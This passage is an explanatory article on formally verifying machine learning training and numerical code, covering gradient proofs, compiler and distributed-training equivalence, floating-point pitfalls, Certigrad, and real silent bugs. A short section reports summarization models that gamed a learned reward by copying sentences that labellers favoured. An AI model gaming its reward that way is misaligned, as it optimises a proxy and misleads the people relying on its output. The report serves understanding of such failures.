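# Formal verification of machine learning training and numerical code

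## What does it mean to prove that training code is correct?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program does what a precise description requires. Computer scientists have used it to verify compilers, file systems and an operating-system kernel. The same methods can apply to training code, the software that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the data. Such a proof concerns the training procedure and its arithmetic. It differs from a robustness certificate, which bounds how far a finished network's output can shift under small changes of input, and from a cryptographic proof of training, which shows that a particular run took place.

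Training code is hard to debug because its bugs are rarely obvious. When a model learns badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poorly chosen model, numerical instability or a bug, and Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) observe in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* that people often assume it is something other than a bug. A model that seems to learn well is only weak evidence that the code is correct. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system in use at Amazon that found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent errors, in which the run continued without an error message but trained or served the wrong model.

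### The training step

A training run repeats one operation many thousands of times. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, which presents a framework for building neural networks inside a proof assistant, write the operation as

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ)

θₜ is the model's parameters after t steps, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Bₜ is the batch, a small sample of the training data. The loss L is a number measuring how badly the model does on that batch, and its gradient ∇L lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would grow if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer Opt uses the gradient to update the parameters. In the simplest case, gradient descent, it computes θₜ − η∇L, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. More elaborate optimizers such as Adam also keep a state sₜ, which holds running averages of past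 gradients and of their squares and is updated at each step.

The formula doesn't specify the loss L, which has to be defined exactly. For language models, Wen and colleagues define it as the mean cross-entropy over the supervised tokens, which is the average penalty over the pieces of text that the model should have predicted. Suppose two chips share a batch, and one holds 10 such tokens while the other holds 30. If each chip computes its own mean and the program then averages the two means, every token on the first chip counts three times as much as a token on the second. The step is then wrong by that definition, even though the program runs and the loss probably falls.

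### From the formula to the chip

No computer executes the formula directly. Several translations lie between it and the hardware, and each needs a theorem of its own.

The engineer writes the model as a program, usually in Python. PyTorch, the most popular framework, can compile that program in three stages (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*). TorchDynamo extracts a computation graph, a network without cycles in which each node is an operation that computes a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of axes) from its input tensors. AOTAutograd builds a second graph that computes derivatives, and TorchInductor turns both graphs into code for the hardware.

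For the extraction, a proof would have to show that program and graph compute the same thing. If p is the program, G the graph and ⟦G⟧ the function that the graph computes, then for all parameters θ and all inputs x

p(θ, x) = ⟦G⟧(θ, x)

This can fail without an error message. In one bug that Yuan and colleagues present, a programmer had defined what it means for two objects to be equal, but the compiled program used Python's built-in comparison instead and produced wrong results.

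The graph of derivatives comes from reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind backpropagation: run the graph forward, then pass derivatives backward from the loss to every parameter. George and colleagues prove, for the graphs their framework supports, that

backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ ȳ

where D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the graph's outputs with respect to its inputs, ᵀ marks the transpose, and ȳ is a list of weights for the outputs. When the only output is the loss and its weight is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient.

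Next the compiler makes the graphs faster by applying rewrite rules and producing kernels. A rewrite rule replaces one tensor expression with another that should compute the same values, and it needs a proof that the two expressions agree for tensors of every permitted shape. A kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics chip, and it needs a proof that it computes the intended operation. This requirement also covers kernels that the compiler did not generate, since *PyGraph* (2025) explains that TorchInductor generates some kernels itself and calls libraries such as cuBLAS for others.

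Large models train on thousands of chips at once. Another layer of software cuts the tensors into pieces, assigns the pieces to chips and inserts the communication that puts the results back together. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, state the requirement in one line. Let f be the model as written for a single device and g the distributed version. Then for every input x

g(x) = f(x)

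They apply this to a whole training step, with the backward pass and the optimizer included.

All of these programs compute with numbers of limited length, so at some point a proof must replace equality with an error bound, showing that for every input in a stated range the computed result is within ε of the exact one. The program's correctness also depends on the hardware carrying out each instruction as its documentation specifies. George and colleagues define 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside their framework, but they treat whether a physical chip matches that definition as a separate question.

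Proofs about neighbouring layers can be combined into one. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes the verified C compiler CompCert, argues that if two successive compiler passes each preserve a program's meaning, so do the two together. The argument requires a precise definition of every intermediate language and a relation that still holds when steps are chained. Equality is such a relation, but accuracy to within ε is not, because two translations that each meet that bound may together be off by 2ε, or by more if the second magnifies the error of the first. Combining floating-point guarantees therefore requires tracking the accumulated error.

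### Specifications and proof assistants

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. A proof assistant is software that lets people write programs, specifications and proofs in one formal language and checks the proofs mechanically. The most relevant proof assistants here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

Selsam and colleagues, who used Lean to build a small training system named Certigrad, introduce the method with a toy problem. It concerns softplus, a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one:

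splus(x) = log(1 + exp x)

A programmer needs its derivative. The specification for a candidate program f is that, for every real number x, f(x) equals the derivative of splus at x. The programmer writes

gsplus(x) = 1/(1 + exp x)

and sets out to prove in Lean that gsplus meets the specification. The work proceeds through tactics, commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. A few tactics unfold the definitions and fix an arbitrary x. Another applies the known rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials, sums and constants. Lean then displays what remains to prove:

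1/(1 + exp x) = exp x/(1 + exp x)

This equation holds only at x = 0, where exp x = 1, so nobody can prove it for every x. The programmer can read the fix from the stuck goal, because its right-hand side is the true derivative. Once the programmer changes gsplus to exp x/(1 + exp x), the same sequence of tactics completes the proof.

The wrong version could have passed many casual checks. Both formulas give 1/2 at x = 0. Everywhere else both are positive, so gradient descent on softplus would still move x in the right direction, but by the wrong amount, and the loss would fall at every step.

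Confidence in the finished proof rests on a small part of Lean called the kernel, a separate program that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks proofs. Tactics are elaborate programs and may well contain bugs, but each has to produce a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel. Independent checkers can also recheck the same proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one, written in Lean itself, that can check all of mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. The paper also proves parts of the kernel correct.

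The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says but that nobody has proved. It includes the proof checker, the hardware, any unverified libraries that the program calls, and the axioms. One false axiom can ruin everything built on it. Selsam and colleagues give the example of x/x = 1 without the condition that x differs from 0. From it follows

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

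and from 0 = 1 follows any theorem whatever, including the theorem that a broken program is correct.

In this and every other result of this kind, "correct" means "agrees with the specification", so the specification is also part of the trusted base. In their advice on validating proofs, Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. If the programmer had mistyped softplus as log(1 + exp(−x)), Lean would have accepted −1/(1 + exp x) as the derivative, which is correct for the mistyped function.

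Writing the specification can be a large job. A compiler's specification includes the meaning of the programming languages involved. One of the builders of the CompCert compiler recalls on the website of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that the team needed ways to validate its own formal definition of C. For training code, Lu and colleagues found that many operators in deep learning frameworks lack mathematical definitions that a verification tool can use, so they had to supply symbolic ones.

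### Tests, proofs and three kinds of guarantee

A test runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that the theorem specifies, so tests can miss an unsound compiler rule. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool of the same name for checking rewrite rules, compares two ways of shrinking a tensor Y. One keeps the first half of the entries along each axis, and the other keeps every second entry. Both then set to zero every entry whose indices, counting from 0, are all at least 1. On a list of four numbers, both give Y[0] followed by a zero. On a 4 × 4 table, the top row is not zeroed, so the first method leaves Y[0,0] and Y[0,1] there, while the second leaves Y[0,0] and Y[0,2]. A rule that treats the two methods as equivalent would pass every test on lists but be wrong for tensors with two or more axes.

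Rounding makes tests of training code even less conclusive, because a correct program and its reference rarely agree to the last digit. Wen and colleagues measure how much the gradients differ between two identical runs, and between a low-precision and a high-precision run of the reference. Their check of a single training step fails only if the discrepancy exceeds four times the larger of these two figures, so it can miss smaller errors. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) concludes that tools that compare the tensors of two runs within a tolerance provide empirical evidence, not formal evidence. Unlike most proofs, however, these tools can test the actual kernels on the actual chips.

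Three main methods give guarantees for all inputs. One is interactive proof, in which a person guides the proof assistant through the argument, as in the softplus example. This method can handle nearly any mathematics, but it requires expert labour.

An automatic solver removes much of that labour for statements of a restricted form. The usual choice is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula about numbers and functions true. The user gives it the opposite of the claim, for instance that some input makes the two sides of a rewrite rule differ. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the claim holds; any input it finds is a counterexample. A solver cannot check infinitely many ranks (numbers of axes) one by one, so Arora and colleagues prove, in ordinary mathematics, that a rule which holds up to a certain rank holds at all ranks. Their tool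 computes that rank for each rule and passes the finitely many remaining cases to the solver.

Translation validation gives up on proving a compiler right for all programs. After each compilation a second program, the validator, compares the output with the input and accepts or rejects it. Leroy sets out how the two approaches relate. Write S ≈ C if the compiled program C preserves the behaviour of the source program S. A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for all S and C,

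if Comp(S) = C, then S ≈ C

and a verified validator comes with a proof that, for all S and C,

if Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C

If every output of an unverified compiler must pass a verified validator, the guarantee is as strong as a verified compiler's, and the validator may be smaller and simpler than the compiler. But the validator will sometimes reject correctly compiled code, since no program can decide equivalence in every case. In practice, researchers combine these methods. Lu and colleagues check one distributed training plan at a time, as in translation validation, and use an SMT solver for the comparison.

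Whatever their method, most researchers in this field prove their theorems over exact real numbers, which no computer can store in full. Lu and colleagues count this as a benefit because rounding noise then cannot obscure a bug. Selsam and colleagues replace the reals with floating-point numbers when they run their program, and concede that this technically invalidates the specification. In the softplus example, Lean evaluates the corrected gsplus at π and returns the right value, 0.958576. At x = 89, however, exp x exceeds the largest number that a 32-bit float can hold and becomes infinity. The program then divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", where the right answer is 1 to within rounding. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−x)) would have returned 1, but it is the same function over the reals, so a specification over the reals gives no reason to prefer it.

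## Which errors in training code would a proof have caught?

Plumbline, the Amazon testing system, provides a detailed recent sample of such errors. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used it to check newly released language models before other teams trained them further. Each check compares one part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference for the training data is the model's official chat template, which determines how a conversation becomes a sequence of tokens. The reference for the weights is the released file, and the reference for the gradients is usually the model's own published implementation, running in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

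The rules are as strict as each quantity allows. Tokens and loaded weights must match exactly, and a resumed run must start from the saved state bit for bit. Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every parameter with "not a number", so any parameter the loader skips keeps that value. To test the export, it trains for one step at a learning rate of zero and requires the exported weights to equal the original ones. Gradients need a tolerance, which is four times the measured noise. The margin is thin, since runs without a known defect reached 3.44 times the noise and the smallest error among the defective steps that failed was 4.35 times.

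Plumbline also runs whole training recipes and checks that they train stably to the end. These runs first revealed 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those 21 was silent. The comparisons with references found 29 of the 32 silent errors first. At least 16 of the 32 occurred in runs that passed the stability checks.

### Why the loss falls anyway

Suppose a program moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηd, where d is whatever direction it has computed, rightly or wrongly. For a small learning rate η,

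L(θ − ηd) ≈ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ) · d

When training code subtracts a small multiple of d from the parameters θ, the loss falls if ∇L(θ) · d is positive. Correct gradient descent uses d = ∇L(θ), but half of all possible directions satisfy this inequality. A falling loss is therefore evidence that the inequality holds, but it doesn't show that every component of d matches the gradient.

The program also computes the loss it displays, so if it leaves out tokens that it should count, the loss on the remaining tokens will still fall. Engineers often don't know what value a correct run would reach. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions could not reveal the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, and the run passed the stability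 checks, which do not assess the loss value.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in the training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 chips for three and a half months. The loss curve looked normal while the weights on different chips drifted apart. The developers took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the fault.

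### Which theorem each error would have broken

Wen and colleagues sort the 61 problems into seven patterns.

| Pattern | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers break under parallelism, packing or other kernels | 14 | 6 |
| Failures depend on sequence length | 9 | 1 |
| The optimizer loses or misapplies updates | 7 | 4 |
| Resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
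| Conversion alters the checkpoint | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to launch | 4 | 0 |

One of the broken layers was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight chips shared the work, and the program summed their contributions, so every chip held the full gradient G for certain weights. It then summed across the chips again, giving those weights a gradient of 8G. This error violates the requirement that a distributed step equal the single-device step, g(x) = f(x), because 8G = G only if G is zero. Averaging two chips' mean losses when the chips hold different numbers of tokens also violates this requirement.

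However, such a proof uses the single-device program as its specification. If the framework's developers misread a new model's design, both versions may contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed. For this reason, Wen and colleagues take their references from the official release. Tests that compare two versions of the same code have the same weakness. In one study that Wen and colleagues cite, comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

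The lost optimizer updates show why the choice of theorem matters. In one run, AdamW, a variant of Adam, updated weights stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1/64 and 1/32 are about 0.00012 apart. If Adam subtracts 0.000005 from a weight near 0.02, the result rounds back to the old weight.

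A proof over the real numbers would not detect this. Neither would a proof that every new weight is accurate to one part in 256, because the unchanged weight meets that bound. The useful statement compares the rounding error with the size of the update. If θ is the old weight, θ′ the exact new one and θ̂ the computed one, it requires, for some ε below 1,

|θ̂ − θ′| ≤ ε |θ′ − θ|

If the weight has not moved, θ̂ = θ and the inequality fails.

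Catching errors in the data pipeline requires a theorem about text processing. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss mask, which selects the tokens that count towards the loss, left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. Trying to prove that the program's tokens and mask equal those defined by the official template for every conversation would have exposed the error. Proofs about the gradient, the compiler and the optimizer would have succeeded despite it, since they apply to whatever loss the program supplies.

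For checkpoints, the saved copies of a run, the basic requirement is that

load(save(s)) = s

for every training state s. A resumed run of GLM-5.3-Flash violated it by losing the optimizer's step count, which Adam uses to correct its running averages. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Loading someone else's file correctly requires a further theorem about the file format. No theorem about the training step can exclude the transposed matrices of gpt-oss-20b, because it holds for all parameters θ, including the wrong ones.

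Of the 32 silent errors, 21 fall under the patterns for data, resumption and conversion. Even a perfect proof of the training step, from the gradient computation down to the chip, would not have caught them.

Ruling out most of the failures on long sequences and on several machines requires other kinds of theorem. Two programs can compute the same values while one uses far more memory, so ruling out an out-of-memory crash requires proving a bound on memory use. Ruling out a hang requires proving that every exchange between chips eventually finishes. Such proofs would prevent expensive crashes, but engineers usually notice these failures anyway.

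### Other counts of silent errors

Plumbline's sample comes from new models on fast-changing frameworks, which may explain why so many of its errors concern templates and file formats. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,000 bugs that developers fixed between 2018 and 2021, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. According to Wen and colleagues, 24.3% of these bugs produced wrong results without a crash. The true share may be higher, since the sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed.

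The most common cause was an incorrect algorithm, which accounted for 152 of the bugs. Of these, 121 involved algorithms specific to deep learning, such as those that compute gradients or merge operations for speed. Proofs of gradients and rewrite rules are meant for this kind of code. Another 142 bugs involved data types, for example a function that always returned 32-bit numbers when it should have matched the type of its input. A stricter type checker could catch many of these without a full proof.

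Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors from real projects. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models before training, places most of them in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. The share of errors that existing proofs could catch therefore depends heavily on which errors researchers collect. Jiang and colleagues also built TrainCheck, which infers relations that hold throughout known-good runs and checks new runs against them. It detected 18 of the 20 errors within one training iteration. Some relations of this kind, such as the equality of all copies of a weight, could also serve as theorems to prove about the code.

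*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* gives a rough success rate for equivalence checking. Its checker, *Emerge*, detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones. But *Emerge* checks inference code, not training code, and it relies on randomized tests for kernels too opaque for a solver to analyze.

### A reversed reward

In 2019 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the procedure. Human labellers saw four continuations and chose the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Training then adjusted GPT-2 to maximize

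R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigned. The second term is a penalty of strength β that keeps the model close to natural language.

A developer reorganizing the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The behaviour fits an objective of −r(x, y) with the penalty still working, presumably because two sign changes cancelled in the penalty term. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training finished.

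The theorem to prove is that the program's reward equals R(x, y) for every x and y. With the bug, the penalty terms cancel and the remaining goal is −r(x, y) = r(x, y), which holds only where the score is zero, so the proof would have failed. An equivalence check between the old code and the reorganized code would also have caught the bug, without needing a formula for the reward. A proof of the gradient computation would have succeeded despite the bug, showing only that the code computes the exact gradient of the reversed objective.

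The project also produced a failure that no proof about the code would have caught. Summarization models trained with the same method mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers disagreed with that preference, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labellers could work quickly by picking whichever summary copied. The program maximized the reward as specified, and the mistake was to treat that reward as a measure of quality.

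Even the published mathematics can be wrong. Ziegler and colleagues print the reward model's loss as the average of log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. Training minimizes a loss, and log p is smallest when p is near 0, so the formula needs a minus sign. The program evidently had the right sign, since the models learned what labellers liked. But a program proved to minimize the printed formula would have trained the reward model to favour the options that labellers rejected.

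### A vanishing token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its model Claude in August and September 2025. The bugs occurred in serving, which means running a finished model to answer users, rather than in training, but training code uses similar compilers and number formats. One bug involved XLA, the compiler that produces code for Google's TPU chips.

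To choose the next token, the serving program ranks the candidates by probability and samples from the most likely ones. The model computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA's default settings let it run some operations in 32 bits, which the TPU handles faster. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then sometimes disagreed, and the program dropped that token. Suppose, for example, that the highest probability is 0.4010. One operation finds this maximum in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that high. Bfloat16 stores 0.4010 as about 0.4004, so the second operation discards the most probable token.

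In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers worked around a symptom of the precision mismatch. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results also changed depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were enabled. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

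A proof over the real numbers would have missed the precision mismatch, just as it would have missed the lost bfloat16 updates. Trying to prove both the compiler and the sampling program correct over floating-point numbers would have exposed it, though which proof fails depends on the compiler's specification. If every bfloat16 operation must round to bfloat16, the compiler's proof fails at the step that raises the precision. If the specification permits extra precision, as XLA's default does, the compiler's proof succeeds, but the sampling program's proof fails because it needs operations to agree in a way the compiler does not guarantee.

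To catch the error in the approximate routine, a proof would have to show that, for every batch size, the routine's result contains the most probable token. The proof would have to cover the compiled TPU code, because the same program gave correct results on CPUs.

The table sets these errors against the proofs available today; it leaves out defective chips, which can corrupt the results of correct software.

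| Error | Layer | Statement that excludes it | Does such a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss mask omits the end of a reply | Data pipeline | Tokens and mask equal the official template's for every conversation | None known; Wen and colleagues test sample data |
| Reversed reward | Objective | The program's reward equals R(x, y) for all x and y | None known for a production system, though the algebra is simple |
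| Wrong derivative, as in the softplus example | Differentiation | Backpropagation returns the transposed derivative applied to the output weights | Yes, by George and colleagues for the graphs they support |
| Gradient eight times too large | Distribution | g(x) = f(x) for the whole training step | Yes, for individual training plans, by Lu and colleagues |
| Lost bfloat16 updates | Optimizer arithmetic | The rounding error is smaller than the update | None known for this optimizer |
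| Lost step count | Checkpointing | load(save(s)) = s | None known for a training framework |
| Transposed matrices | Checkpoint conversion | Loaded weights equal those that the file format defines | None known |
| Vanishing token (serving) | Compiler and kernels | The compiled code always keeps the most probable token | Only in part: Arora and colleagues prove rewrite rules, not the final TPU code |
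| Summaries that copy | Specification | None: the program meets its specification | Not applicable |

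## What did Certigrad prove, and how?

Certigrad is a small machine learning system written in Lean. Selsam and colleagues presented it as the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a machine learning system. A user assembles a model from Certigrad's building blocks, and Certigrad computes the gradients by a form of backpropagation. Its central theorem concerns these gradients. The softplus example needed only the derivative of a fixed function, but Certigrad's theorem also covers models that draw random numbers while computing the loss. It therefore has to connect calculus with probability, and both with a program that can run.

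### The gradient of a random loss

Such a model is a stochastic computation graph. Some of its nodes apply a fixed function to their inputs, while others draw a random value from a distribution that depends on their inputs. The loss is the expected value of the sum of the leaf nodes, which feed no other node. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) describes these graphs and a way to estimate the gradient of the loss in one backward pass.

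Selsam and colleagues illustrate it with a simple variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images into short codes and to reconstruct the images from the codes. For an image x the loss is

L(W₁, W₂) = E[cost(x, sigmoid(W₂z))], with z ~ N(softplus(W₁x), I)

W₁ and W₂ are parameter matrices. W₁ sets the mean of the Gaussian distribution from which the model draws the code z. W₂ turns z back into an image, and the cost measures how far this image is from the original. The I means that the components of z vary independently, each with variance 1.

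Computing this expected value exactly would require an integral over every possible z, which is impractical for a realistic network. The program instead draws one z and uses it to estimate the gradient. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient, and this is what Selsam and colleagues proved. For every graph g and parameter θ that meet certain conditions,

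E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here X stands for the values at the graph's nodes in one random run, cost is the sum of the values at the leaf nodes, and bprop is Certigrad's backpropagation program.

A program can easily get this wrong. Suppose z ~ N(θ, 1) and the loss is z². The expected loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A program that draws z and then treats it as a constant finds no θ in z² and returns 0 every time. To find a correct estimate, write p(z; θ) for the density of z and c(z) for the loss:

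∇θ ∫ p(z; θ) c(z) dz = ∫ c(z) ∇θ p(z; θ) dz = ∫ p(z; θ) c(z) ∇θ log p(z; θ) dz

The last integral is the average of c(z) ∇θ log p(z; θ), a quantity that a program can compute from a single draw. Statisticians call this quantity the score-function estimator. In the example it is z²(z − θ), and its average is indeed 2θ. If the loss also contains θ directly, the program adds the ordinary derivative of the loss.

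### One description of a distribution, two uses

Certigrad represents a distribution in two ways because the theorem is about expected values, while running the program requires samples. In proofs, a distribution is an operator that takes any function and returns its expected value. During execution, it is a procedure that takes the state of a random number generator and returns a sample and the generator's new state.

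If developers wrote the two versions separately, the versions might not match, and developers could then conclude nothing about the samples from a theorem about the averages. Selsam and colleagues have the developer describe each distribution once, using three constructions, and Lean derives both versions from that description by fixed rules.

| Construction | Expected value of f | Execution |
|---|---|---|
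| sample: draw from a basic distribution with density p | ∫ p(x) f(x) dx | Run the sampler that comes with p |
| det: return a fixed value x | f(x) | Return x and leave the generator unchanged |
| compose: draw x from one distribution, then draw from another that depends on x | Average f over the second draw for each x, then average the results over x | Run one sampler, then pass its result and the new generator state to the other |

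For example, the description "draw z from N(1, 1), then return z²" has mean ∫ p(z) z² dz = 2 by the rules for expected values, and a person can prove theorems about that integral. Under the rules for execution, the program returns 1.69 if the generator produces z = 1.3.

The match between the two versions still depends on an unproved assumption. Each basic distribution consists of a density and a sampler, and no theorem shows that the sampler follows the density. If a developer paired the Gaussian density with a sampler for some other distribution, every proof would still pass, but the program would return biased gradients. Selsam and colleagues note that they could have built all their distributions from uniform random numbers, leaving only one sampler to trust, but for convenience they took well-understood distributions such as the Gaussian as basic. Even the uniform numbers would have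 come from a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic and only imitates randomness.

### The conditions on the model

The equation does not hold for every graph. The final theorem has four preconditions, and small examples show what each one excludes.

The graph must be well formed. Among other things, every node needs its own identifier, because if two nodes shared one, a program that looks up values by identifier would mix up their values. Every leaf must also be a single number, because a list of numbers would not give a single loss to differentiate.

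The gradients must exist. The structure of the graph determines which nodes matter for the gradient, and those nodes must be differentiable whatever values the random nodes take. Read literally, this condition rules out some common networks, because the ReLU function, max(0, x), has no derivative at 0, and a Gaussian draw can in principle be exactly 0. The example above avoids the problem by using softplus and the sigmoid, which are smooth everywhere. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* gives counterexamples to the argument, often made by engineers, that isolated points without a derivative cannot matter because a random draw almost never hits them.

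The integrals must exist, which excludes models whose expected loss is infinite. For example, let z ~ N(0, 1) and let the loss be exp(θz²). The expected loss is 1/√(1 − 2θ) when θ is below 1/2 and infinite otherwise. At θ = 0.6, every draw still produces a finite loss and gradient, so the program would run normally even though the gradient it was estimating doesn't exist.

Finally, it must be legitimate to differentiate under the integral sign, which is the first step in the derivation of the score-function estimator. This step can fail even when every function involved is smooth. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the loss be

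(θ³/z²) exp(−θ²/z)

The expected loss is θ exp(−θ²), which has slope 1 at θ = 0. But for each fixed z, the loss has slope 0 there, so a program that differentiates the sampled loss returns 0 on every draw, and averaging the draws gives 0 instead of 1.

Functions like this one are contrived. Selsam and colleagues observe that machine learning models nearly always satisfy such conditions and that most developers ignore them. But the theorem applies to a particular model only after someone has proved that the model satisfies the conditions. No program can decide all of the conditions for every possible model, so the researchers wrote a tactic that looks for the simple reasons typical models satisfy them. They used it to prove the conditions for the variational autoencoder they later trained.

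### Building the proof

Selsam and colleagues started the proof before they had a working program; their first version of bprop returned zero. They derived much of the code from proof goals that failed. When the proof needed induction over some data structure, they made the program recurse over that structure. When the proof showed that a branch had to return a value with a particular average, they worked backwards to find such a value.

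The program this process produced was slow because it handled one parameter at a time and did not memoize (store intermediate results for reuse). In backpropagation, if each node in a chain of 20 uses its predecessor twice, a program that recomputes every derivative whenever it needs one can do about a million evaluations (2²⁰) instead of 20.

The researchers then wrote a faster program that handled all parameters together and used memoization, and they proved that it always returns the same result as the simple, slow one. Equal results have equal averages, so the theorem about unbiased gradients also holds for the faster program. The researchers therefore needed calculus and probability only in the proof about the simple program, since the proof about the faster one only compared the two programs.

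The memoizing code was short, but the researchers made two mistakes in it, one conceptual and one syntactic. The comparison proof exposed both and made it clear how to fix them. These errors are the paper's most direct evidence that the method finds bugs in code its writers thought was simple. But they are the only implementation errors the paper reports in the fast program, so they are weak evidence of how often a proof would catch bugs that a good test suite would miss. A randomized comparison of the fast and slow programs might well have caught them too.

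The proof also exposed errors in the specification. While proving the slow program correct, the team found that it needed to require well-formed graphs and differentiability. It found the two conditions on integrals only later, because it had begun with axioms it knew to be false.

The team had to write its own mathematical libraries, and it assumed standard facts about real numbers, integrals and gradients instead of deriving them from first principles. To save effort, the early axioms left out the requirement that functions be integrable. Like the axiom x/x = 1, axioms of this kind lead to a contradiction. Let f(x) be 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise. Then f(x + 1) equals f(x) plus a block of width 1 and height 1. Shifting a function does not change its integral, so if integrals always add,

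∫ f = ∫ f + 1

and therefore 0 = 1. The fault is that f has no finite integral, and a sound axiom would have excluded it.

Selsam and colleagues judged that a developer who isn't trying to cheat would be very unlikely to stumble on such a contradiction. They finished the main proof using the false axioms, then corrected the axioms and carried the extra conditions through the system. The correction added the two preconditions on integrals and didn't change the program. That outcome supports their judgement in this case, but they couldn't have known it beforehand. The judgement would also be less safe with automated proof search, which may use any axioms that prove the goal.

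The Certigrad team realized in hindsight that they had eliminated all the bugs before proving most of the supporting lemmas, so they expect that a partial proof could bring many of the benefits for relatively little effort. They also report that the method substantially increased their total workload but made the work less mentally demanding, because the computer kept track of how the parts fitted together.

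### Rewriting a model to reduce noise

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be too noisy to use. For example, if the loss is exp(θz²), with z ~ N(0, 1) and θ = 0.4, the expected loss has a gradient and the sampled gradient is unbiased, but its variance is infinite. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) note in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the general unbiased estimator for these graphs often has high variance. Researchers therefore rewrite models by hand into forms with the same loss but less noisy gradients, and algebra mistakes can change the loss without anyone noticing. Selsam and colleagues proved two such rewrites correct for all models to which they apply.

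One of them, reparameterization, replaces a node that draws from N(μ, σ²) with three nodes, which draw ε from N(0, 1), multiply it by σ and add μ. The result has the same distribution, but the random draw no longer depends on any parameter, so the program can differentiate the rest of the graph in the ordinary way.

In the earlier example, z ~ N(θ, 1) becomes z = θ + ε. The loss is then (θ + ε)² and its derivative is 2(θ + ε), which also averages 2θ. At θ = 1 both methods give 2 on average, but the score-function estimate has a variance of 30, compared with 4 for the reparameterized estimate, so it would need 7.5 times as many draws to reach the same precision. Certigrad's proof establishes that the two models have the same loss. Whether the variance falls depends on the model, and the proof does not cover it.

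The other rewrite replaces a random estimate with an exact formula. The loss of a variational autoencoder includes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard Gaussian. A program can estimate this term from samples, but for Gaussians the integral has a closed form, and using it removes the noise that sampling would add.

Selsam and colleagues motivate their method with the kind of mistake that can creep into such a formula. A programmer needs the average of the standard Gaussian's log density when x comes from N(μ, σ²). In one dimension the log density is −½(x² + log 2π), and the average of x² is σ² + μ², so the answer is

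−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π)

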